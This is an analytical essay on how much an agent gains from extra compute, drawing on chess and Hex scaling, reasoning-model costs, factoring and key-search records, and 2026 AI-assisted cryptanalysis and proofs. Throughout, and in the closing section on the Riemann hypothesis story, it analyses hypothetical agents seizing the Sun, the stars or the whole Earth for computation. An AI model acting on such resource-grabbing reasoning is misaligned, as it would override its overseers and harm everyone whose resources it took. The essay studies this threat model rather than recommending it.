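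Programmers often measure the gain from doubling a chess engine's thinking time by matching it against a copy of itself that has half the time. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, gained 303 rating points from a doubling when the copy with less time examined about 2,000 positions per move, but only 79 when that copy examined about two million. Stronger engines also tend to gain less. In matches from October 2021, Fruit 2.1, rated about 2,700, gained between 112 and 124 points from each of four doublings, from one second per move to 16. Stockfish 14, rated about 3,700, gained 38, 35, 15 and 24 from the same doublings. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a discussion on a chess programmers' forum, put the gain at about 70 points in the past and almost nothing for today's top engines, which fits the trend but is an impression rather than a measurement.

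Draws explain much of the decline. Stockfish 14 drew 89% of its games in the last of those matches, and according to its developers' *Frequently Asked Questions*, top engines draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. If an engine makes a losing mistake in one game in ten and draws the rest, even a perfect opponent can score at most 55% against it, a lead of 35 points. Testers now often start from positions that favour one side so that more games produce a winner.

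Better software also helps less when a chess engine has more time to think. Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for successive versions of Stockfish. Between September 2020 and January 2026, the engine gained 227 points in fast games but only 135 in the slowest ones, where the older version already had time to find good moves.

Draws can't fully explain why the gains shrink. In Fog of War chess, players can't see squares that their own pieces can't reach. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), a program called Obscuro played this game against a copy of itself with half the time, with 10,000 games at each doubling. Fewer than one game in six was a draw. Converted to Elo, the first three doublings, starting from a sixteenth of a second per move, were worth about 45 points each. The last three, ending at 16 seconds, were worth about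 16 each. Luck may have a similar effect to draws in this game, since a good move can still lose to a piece the player couldn't see.

### Hex and the plateau at perfect play

Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, so we can't tell how far the best engines are from it. Hex is easier to study because a program called MoHex plays it perfectly on small boards. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins, with no draws.

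Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In AlphaZero, a network improves by playing against itself while a search program helps it look ahead. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, ran about 700 million games between them, and set the rating of perfect play at zero.

The results followed the same pattern on every board. With very little training compute, the networks played no better than at random. After that, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off at perfect play. That is about 150 points per doubling, so by the Elo formula, a player with twice the compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it with a simple lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion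 to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that lottery two thirds of the time.

Performance plateaued early on small boards. Jones's program learned to play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. For an agent that cared only about winning on that board, a second card would only make learning faster. But each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute, or roughly 300 days on the same card. An agent that wanted to master ever larger boards would always have a use for more compute.

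A network can also use compute during play to look further ahead before each move. Jones found that a tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play, until no search was left to replace. Because training happens once and search happens at every move, an agent that expects to play many games has more reason to train.

### Five fields over several decades

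Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each, performance rose by a roughly constant amount whenever compute rose tenfold.

| Field | Data | Growth in compute | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
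| Chess | 31 results, 1957 to 2019 | 100 million-fold | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 100 billion-fold | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | 22 results from the US weather agency | Nearly a trillion-fold | 0.33 °F less error three days ahead | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs | 100,000-fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 groups of BP's offshore wells | 200,000-fold | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

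Thompson and colleagues suggest why the gains take so much compute. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means examining a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

The figures in the last column are not the share of progress caused by faster hardware, because software improved over the same decades and the two effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1994 home computer, whereas IBM used a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997. Thompson and colleagues still argue that compute causes improvement, partly because forecasters test this directly by running a model for longer than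 usual and checking whether the forecast gets better.

The protein and oil results are weaker because the protein data cover only five programs, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data. The BP estimate also allows for drilling getting harder by about 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easy sites. Taken at face value, it implies that BP had to more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate steady. An agent with a modest, fixed standard could therefore need more and more compute if its task keeps getting harder.

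None of these trends can continue indefinitely. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If every tenfold increase in compute removed another third of a degree, the error would reach zero after nine more increases and could not fall any further.

### Trying the same problem many times

One way to use extra compute with a language model is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Its output is partly random, so the answers differ, and one may be right even if most are wrong. This helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests.

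In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues made repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems with language models, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. As k rose, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor. Once most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share that remain unsolved.

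With repeated independent attempts at a single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks quickly, as it did with the paperclip maker's spares. The average failure rate across many problems falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of difficulty. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the average then depends on a few that it almost never solves.

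Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one set on any attempt. In a second set, its chances vary by problem and are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so it also solves half the problems on the first attempt. The share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/2^k in the first set and 1/(k + 1) in the second.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, all problems equally hard | Unsolved, mixed difficulty |
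|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically none | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 0.1% |

An agent with only one problem to solve may also face the slower returns if it doesn't know how hard the problem is. If it picks a problem at random from the mixed set, the chance that its next attempt will succeed after k failures is 1/(k + 2), because every failure is evidence that the problem is hard. After 100 failures the chance is still about 1%. If a solution is worth one unit of utility and each attempt uses up a thousandth of a unit, the agent should give up after 998 failures. If each attempt used up a tenth as much, it should persist about ten times longer. In most cases it would succeed long before then, so it would usually need little compute but occasionally a lot.

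### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they can use extra compute on a single attempt. Researchers call the compute a model uses to produce answers inference compute, to distinguish it from training compute. They often count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The philosopher Toby Ord examined early results for reasoning models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with compute. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the compute, so a straight line on such a chart means that every further gain of the same size needs several times more compute than the last.

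Ord pointed out that brute-force repeated sampling produces similar lines as success rises from about 20% to 80%, so the charts alone didn't show whether o1 was doing anything cleverer. To show that, a developer would need a steeper line than brute force gives, or one that levels off at a higher score. Ord guessed that o1 did do better than brute force.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a set of visual puzzles at a setting that used about $3,000 of compute per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3.

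Agents that carry out whole tasks also show diminishing returns. The evaluation group METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, studied how the horizons of several 2025 models grew with spending. At first, each extra dollar added more to the horizon than the one before, but later dollars added less, until the horizon hardly grew at all. GPT-5 used about $13 of compute per hour of human work on tasks of about 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

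Because returns increase at first, an agent that applied the stopping rule one dollar at a time could stop too early. Once returns plateau, buying more time on the same model helps very little, so the agent needs a better model to improve further.

How much training can replace thinking time is disputed. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In Hex, by contrast, ten times more training replaced 15 times more searching. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers Ord's figure uncertain because it relies on a few points from the o1 charts, which have no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably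 improved since. It agrees that extra thinking is often more efficient for problems a model can already solve sometimes, but training can also make new problems solvable.

### Two readings of a logarithmic curve

Many of these results are roughly logarithmic over some range, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of performance. Ord calls such exponential growth in required compute the signature of brute force, and notes that computer scientists often treat it as a sign that a problem is intractable. A more optimistic reader can point out that the next doubling will be as useful as the last.

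If performance is a × log₂(C), where C is the number of machines, each new machine adds less than the last, but each doubling adds the same amount, a. One more machine adds about 1.44 × a/C, which is almost nothing when there are already a million, while another million adds a. An agent that has to work for every machine will soon stop acquiring them, but one whose supply keeps doubling at regular intervals will keep improving at a steady rate. Chess programs had such a supply for decades. According to Thompson and colleagues, their compute grew by about 38% a year and their ratings rose by about 38 points a year.

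The conclusion also depends on how one measures performance. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, then playing strength, a number proportional to the odds of beating a fixed opponent, rises as a power of compute. The table applies the chess slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute to a program that starts level with an opponent whose compute stays fixed. It treats every game as a win or a loss.

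| Compute | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

An agent that wants a higher rating gains the same amount from each tenfold increase in compute, while one that wants to win games gets most of its possible gain from the first two increases. If its opponent also bought more compute, the agent that wants to win would have a new reason to buy more, as agent C did once it had a rival.

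A logarithmic curve may also be only the middle of an S-shaped one, because Hex ratings stop at perfect play and benchmark scores stop at 100%. The middle alone doesn't show how many more doublings of compute will help. For an agent with plenty of resources, that number matters more than the slope. An agent three doublings from perfect play can use only eight times its current compute, while one 60 doublings away could use about a billion billion times as much.

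### What falling prices do to demand

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

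The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI (February 2026) give lower estimates of five- to tenfold a year. Benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than on real work. But the prices customers pay have fallen too. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the effective price businesses paid for tokens had dropped 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic since the start of August.

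These price drops weaken Ord's worry that the best agents will be too expensive to use, because a price that is impractical today may be trivial in two years. They also change how much compute is worth acquiring for an agent. The next table shows this effect when compute becomes 13 times cheaper, assuming the agent's utility is proportional to its performance.

| What extra compute adds | Compute the agent then buys | Total spending |
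|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed score | The same | One thirteenth |
| Each doubling halves the share of unsolved problems | 3.6 times as much | 28% of what it was |
| The same gain with each doubling | 13 times as much | The same |
| Performance grows with the square root of compute | 169 times as much | 13 times as much |

With logarithmic returns, the agent spends the same amount on compute whatever the price. As compute gets cheaper, its spending rises only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, or if the lower price makes new uses possible.

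In computer chess, by contrast, Thompson and colleagues found that the price of the hardware behind top programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell. Programs kept getting stronger, but the field had met its main goal of beating the world champion and no longer needed a supercomputer to do it.

Spending by AI companies has grown even as prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Much of this growth could come from new customers, harder tasks, and training new models to keep up with competitors. A company that only wanted to match its 2023 models' scores on the same questions could now do so for a tiny fraction of what it paid then.

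## Returns to compute in breaking codes

Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, need to know how much compute it takes to break a code so they can choose keys that no attacker has enough compute to find. As a result, the returns to compute are better documented in cryptography than in almost any other field. Cryptographers have formulas for how the work grows with key size, and they occasionally test a formula by breaking a bigger key than anyone has broken before. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set a record that year, explained that researchers need regular records to keep recommended key sizes up to date.

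### Trying every key

A key is a secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. If it is k bits long, there are 2^k possible keys. In exhaustive key search, an agent tries them one after another until one turns the message into readable text. After trying N different keys, its chance of having found the right one is:

**N / 2^k**

Each key tried adds the same amount to the chance of having found the right one, until that chance reaches one. After that, more compute does not help find that key. By contrast, each of the paperclip maker's spares added less than the one before.

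Unlike a language model's failure at a problem of unknown difficulty, each failed guess at a key also makes the next guess more likely to succeed, because it leaves one fewer wrong key to try. Suppose there are 1,000 possible keys, each attempt uses up one unit of utility, and the right key is worth 600. The first attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, so its expected value is only 0.6 units, less than the one unit it uses. But an agent that continues until it finds the key will make about 500 attempts on average, for a net gain of about 100 units. If each unit of compute always uses up the same amount of utility, an agent should therefore either search until it finds the key or never start.

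Each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows the chance of success for an agent that can try 2^65 keys and for agents with more compute.

| Key length in bits | 2^65 keys tried | 1,000 times more compute | 10^30 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 | 0.1% | 98% | 100% |
| 128 | 1 in 10^19 | 1 in 10^16 | 100% |
| 165 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^27 | 79% |
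| 256 | 3 in 10^58 | 3 in 10^55 | 3 in 10^28 |

With 10^30 times more compute, an agent could break keys only about 100 bits longer, just as it could solve travelling salesman problems with only about 100 more cities. Whoever chose the key could cancel this gain by adding 100 bits.

Extra compute has no value for breaking a one-time pad, in which the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Trying every key produces every possible message of that length, so the agent cannot tell which is the real one.

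### Factoring, between polynomial and exponential

RSA, a widely used encryption system, has a public key that includes the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. A proposed factorization is easy to check, because multiplying the two primes takes almost no time.

The fastest known general method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. In Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé's *Universal security*, a note on comparing key lengths, the work needed to factor an n-bit number grows in proportion to:

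**exp(1.923 × (ln 2^n)^(1/3) × (ln ln 2^n)^(2/3))**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sieve's exponent grows slightly faster than the cube root of n. In an exponential method it would grow in proportion to n, and in a polynomial one only with the logarithm of n. By this formula, the sieve's work doubles with about every 25 extra bits when n is near 900 and about every 40 when n is near 2,048, while the work of a key search doubles with every extra bit.

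| Method | Largest size now | With 1,000 times more compute | With 10^30 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key search, 2^n steps | 65 bits | 75 bits | 165 bits |
| Number field sieve | 896 bits | About 1,170 bits | About 5,900 bits |
| A hypothetical factoring method with n³ steps | 896 bits | 8,960 bits | 9 trillion bits |

The sieve's figures in the last column are only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out details that matter over such a wide range.

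For decades, the sieve's growth rate rested partly on unproven assumptions. In November 2026, Google's AI agents proved without those assumptions that a method can factor any whole number at this rate. The best rate proved before then dated from 1992 and was much slower, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the proof gives attackers no faster method (BigGo Finance, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*, 2026). The proof makes the estimates more certain but doesn't change them, so it gives an agent no reason to buy more or fewer machines.

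### What the records took

In 1988, factoring a 100-digit number, or about 330 bits, took the equivalent of a century on a computer running a million instructions a second. The table gives the compute reported for more recent records. The figures for 2009 come from Lenstra and colleagues, and the others come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year. The values in the last column are calculated from the sieve's formula.

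| Date | Size of number | Reported compute | Estimated work (768 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 768 bits | About 2,000 core-years | 1 |
| December 2019 | 795 bits | About 900 core-years | 2.3 |
| February 2020 | 829 bits | About 2,700 core-years | 6 |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | About 13.5 GPU-years | 16 |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | About 30 GPU-years | 41 |

The formula predicts well when the problems are close in size. It predicts that the 829-bit number needed 2.7 times as much work as the 795-bit one, and the team that did both reported using three times as much. Between the two records of September 2026, it predicts that the work grew by a factor of 2.6, and the reported factor was 2.2.

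The table also shows that each core-year achieved about five times as much for the 795-bit number as for the 768-bit one a decade earlier. The larger number was more than twice as hard to factor but took less than half as many core-years. Faster cores and better software both contributed, but the reported totals don't separate their effects.

Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, set the 862-bit record. Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, then factored the 896-bit number with help from the company's model, Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). The formula suggests this would have taken about 18,000 core-years with 2020 hardware and software. It took about 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 cores.

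That improvement came from running existing software on GPUs, not from a new way of factoring. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt the software. The old program could not use GPUs and the adapted one needed them, so it makes little sense to assign percentages of the credit to hardware and software.

AI's contribution is even harder to measure. Scientific American first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, while noting conflicting accounts, but *Is RSA broken?* now lists the record as AI-assisted. Nobody has published a comparison with programmers doing the same job unaided. AI agents saved programmers' time, which may have brought the records forward by months or years, but they did not change how quickly the work grows with the size of the number.

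Both runs used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Lu estimated that the 862-bit factorisation would have cost about $400,000 at market prices. Using idle machines takes electricity but displaces almost no other work, so an agent that owns some may reasonably use them for a goal that would never justify buying new ones. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's argument that easily acquired resources are worth having even when they add little.

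The next standard size, 1,024 bits, would take about 30 times as much work as 896 bits, roughly 900 GPU-years. A large company could do that much computation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's AI agents have since found a way to factor keys of this size with less work, although larger keys remain secure.

Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record, or a trillion GPU-years. At the price Lu estimated, it would cost about $30 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly economic output. Even an agent with a thousand times more money than any company would have far less than that.

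### Boiling pools, lakes and seas

Bits can make these differences look smaller than they are. Lenstra and colleagues proposed a more intuitive scale, based on a remark in a 2010 talk by Emmanuel Thomé. He estimated that factoring the 768-bit number had taken enough energy to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil, about half a million kilowatt-hours. A key offers "pool security" if breaking it would take enough energy to bring one pool to the boil.

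| What the energy would bring to the boil | Ordinary secret key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| A teaspoon of water | 35 bits | 242 bits |
| A shower | 50 bits | 453 bits |
| An Olympic pool | 65 bits | 745 bits |
| A day's rain in the Netherlands | 80 bits | 1,130 bits |
| Lake Geneva | 90 bits | 1,440 bits |
| The Mediterranean | 105 bits | 1,990 bits |
| All the water on Earth | 114 bits | 2,380 bits |

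Boiling all the water on Earth takes more than 500 trillion times as much energy as boiling a pool, but that extra energy would let an agent break an ordinary key only 49 bits longer. Searching every 128-bit key would take enough energy to boil all that water about 16,000 times. The Sun's entire output for a year would be enough to search every 140-bit key.

Better technology reduces the energy needed to break a key of a given length. On the original figures, factoring an 896-bit number should take the energy to boil about 80 pools. If Weis's GPUs used about one kilowatt each, including cooling, the run took the energy to boil little more than one. That 80-fold improvement since 2009 lets the same energy break an ordinary key about six bits longer. A trillionfold improvement would add 40 bits.

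### The thermodynamic limit

Physics puts a limit on how far this kind of improvement can go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

**kT × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that tries keys in the usual way erases many bits per key, but suppose it erased only one.

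Searching every 128-bit key would then take about 270 billion kilowatt-hours, or roughly 1% of the electricity the world uses in a year. That is about one eight-trillionth of the energy needed on the pool scale. So if computers ever came close to the limit, thermodynamics alone would not prevent such a search.

Even a perfectly efficient search for a 256-bit key would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 3 × 10^22 years. Bostrom and colleagues' upper estimate of the number of stars humanity could reach is 10^20. If an agent collected all the light from that many stars like the Sun, the search would take about 275 years. If the key were 44 bits longer, the search would take about five quadrillion years, and the stars would burn out before it finished.

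The energy limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer in deep space could use about 100 times less energy than one at room temperature, which would let it search keys almost seven bits longer with the same energy. The limit also applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer can work reversibly, erasing almost nothing until the end. Nobody has built a large machine that does this, and it would still need time and hardware to work through the keys.

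An agent's chance of finding the key rises in proportion to the number of keys it tries, all the way to 2^256, so more resources would still help even after it had used up the Earth. A year of the Sun's output, used with perfect efficiency, would give it about a 4 in 10^23 chance of success. If finding the key were all it cared about, and it had no better method and nothing to lose, it would take the Sun. But even the slightest competing concern would stop it, because it would be risking something for almost no chance of success. Finding one key is a threshold goal, but reaching the threshold can take more energy than all the stars within the agent's reach could supply.

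### How a better algorithm moves the barrier

All these estimates assume that the agent uses the best method known today. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that a suitable design could factor a 2,048-bit number with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A year earlier, Craig Gidney had estimated just under a million. Nobody has built such a machine, and *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's method. Still, an agent that wanted to factor a 2,048-bit number would do far better to work on quantum computers than to collect a trillion GPUs.

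A polynomial-time method for ordinary computers might reduce the compute needed to break codes without new hardware. On 25 November 2026, Scott Aaronson wrote that several sources had said OpenAI or Anthropic might have found such a method, but he could not confirm it.

Quantum computers help much less with key search. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds a k-bit key in about 2^(k/2) steps, so finding a 256-bit key takes about as many steps as finding a 128-bit key by ordinary search. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if the only way to learn about a key is to try it. Extra hardware also speeds up Grover's algorithm less than it speeds up ordinary search, since 1,000 machines finish only about 32 times as fast as one.

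But real codes have mathematical structure that an attacker may be able to exploit. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used a Claude model to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated work needed to break HAWK before and after this discovery. The figures for the two larger versions count elementary operations called gates, so they are not directly comparable with those for the first.

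| Version of HAWK | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

The model, working as a team of agents, developed and checked the result in about 60 hours. The result would speed up an attack on HAWK-1024 by more than a 10^30-fold increase in hardware would. But the two larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and the work required still grows exponentially with their size.

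Such improvements are not always available. The same project found a new attack on AES, the most widely used system for encryption with a shared secret key, but it works only on versions with some steps removed. Neither result affected any system in use. Successes are also more likely to be published than failed attempts, so HAWK is a poor guide to what 60 hours of research achieves on average.

### The lattice results of November 2026

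HAWK belongs to lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the codes rely on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given point. Many practical systems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make them more efficient.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 131,000 for a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, and by 2^256 for one that takes 2^n steps.

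The new algorithm is a huge improvement on paper, but it has no practical use so far. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who assess claimed breaks, examined how it applies to two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that attacking them with the new algorithm takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions.

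Structured lattices are built from components of a certain size, and the new algorithm has its advantage when that size becomes extremely large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the size fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concluded that users of these standards should do nothing for now, because replacing keys in a hurry risks mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

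CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace a code quickly.

Anthropic's research also made some codes look safer. It found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. An agent trying to break these systems therefore has reason to expect less from further research.

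### More machines or better methods

If C is the number of steps an agent can carry out and W is the number a full search takes, its chance of success is C/W until C reaches W. Doubling the agent's machines therefore has the same effect as halving the work, and Omohundro's resource balance principle applies to the choice between them.

Whether more compute is worth acquiring usually depends on how far the agent is from success. An agent that needs 30 times more compute can buy or borrow it, as someone hoping to factor a 1,024-bit number might. But an agent that can try 2^80 keys in search of a 128-bit key has about a 4 in 10^15 chance of success, and doubling its hardware would add only the same again. A research project with a one in a million chance of discovering a practical shortcut would improve its chances by nearly 300 million times as much as doubling the hardware.

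When success is far off, an agent should spend on research before it spends on a larger search. A discovery won't necessarily reduce the agent's demand for machines. If the full search takes W steps, each step adds 1/W to the chance of success, so reducing W makes every machine more valuable until the search is complete.

Suppose an agent gains one unit of utility from finding a key and loses a millionth of a unit for every 2^60 steps of computation. If a full search takes 2^100 steps, the agent would lose about a million units, so it buys no compute. If a discovery reduces the search to 2^75 steps, the agent would lose only about 0.03 units, so its demand for compute rises from zero to as many as 2^75 steps. If another discovery reduces the search to 2^50 steps, its demand falls almost back to zero.

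An agent that wants to break as many keys as possible would instead have more reason to buy machines after the second discovery, as long as there were keys left to break. It could use the same method on every key of that type, so each machine would break far more keys than before.

Research into shortcuts may also have no natural stopping point. An agent can stop searching for a key once it has found and checked it, but if it fails to find a shortcut, it can't be sure that none exists. Nobody has proved that the codes in common use are secure against every fast method. For codes whose keys are much shorter than their messages, a general proof of this kind would also prove that P ≠ NP.

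An AI agent that switches from searching for keys to looking for better methods still needs compute for reasoning. The HAWK attack took 60 hours of reasoning, a tiny amount compared with the search it made unnecessary. How much more compute an agent would want depends on how quickly extra reasoning produces new mathematics.

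## Returns to compute in proving theorems

In the best-known story about an agent acquiring compute for thinking, people tell a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine turns the Earth into computers to work on it.

Writers credit the story of a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though not always with confidence. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Minsky suggested that such a machine might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", the machine converts the whole solar system into computronium, matter arranged for computing. That entry lists Minsky only as a possible source and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom retold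 the story in *Superintelligence* as an example of infrastructure profusion.

The story assumes that the search for a proof is long, that more hardware shortens it, and that the machine has no other goal. Events in 2026 provided some evidence about the first two. Mathematical results can't test the third, because it is about the machine's goals.

### What the proofs of 2026 took

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the number of output tokens (the tokens a model generates) for three large efforts. Anthropic has not disclosed the compute used for a fourth, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

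| Goal | Output tokens | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, August | 31 million | Two sessions | No proof, but a partial result |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | About 6 billion | 11 days | A known proof in a form computers can check |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | About 130 billion | 88 hours, plus 17 for the computer-checked version | A new proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Undisclosed | Months | A new proof |

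The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one vertical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going, and it spent another day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of these developed the key ideas, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Claude eventually proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. An agent that valued each percentage point equally would have gained a good deal from the 31 million tokens Claude used, but one that wanted only a full proof would have gained nothing, since Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to one.

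Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Claude's task was to write a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The successful attempt used a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London already had a five-year grant for the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

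The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the open problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. OpenAI also ran agents on the other open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and on several easier problems. Across all of these problems, including Navier–Stokes, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens.

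Token counts from different models are not strictly comparable and leave out training compute, but they give a sense of scale. At an illustrative price of $50 per million output tokens, the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis would cost about $1,550, the Fermat project $300,000, the Navier–Stokes proof $6.5 million, and all of OpenAI's attempts together $15 million. Factoring a 2,048-bit number with the sieve would cost about two billion times as much as all of OpenAI's attempts.

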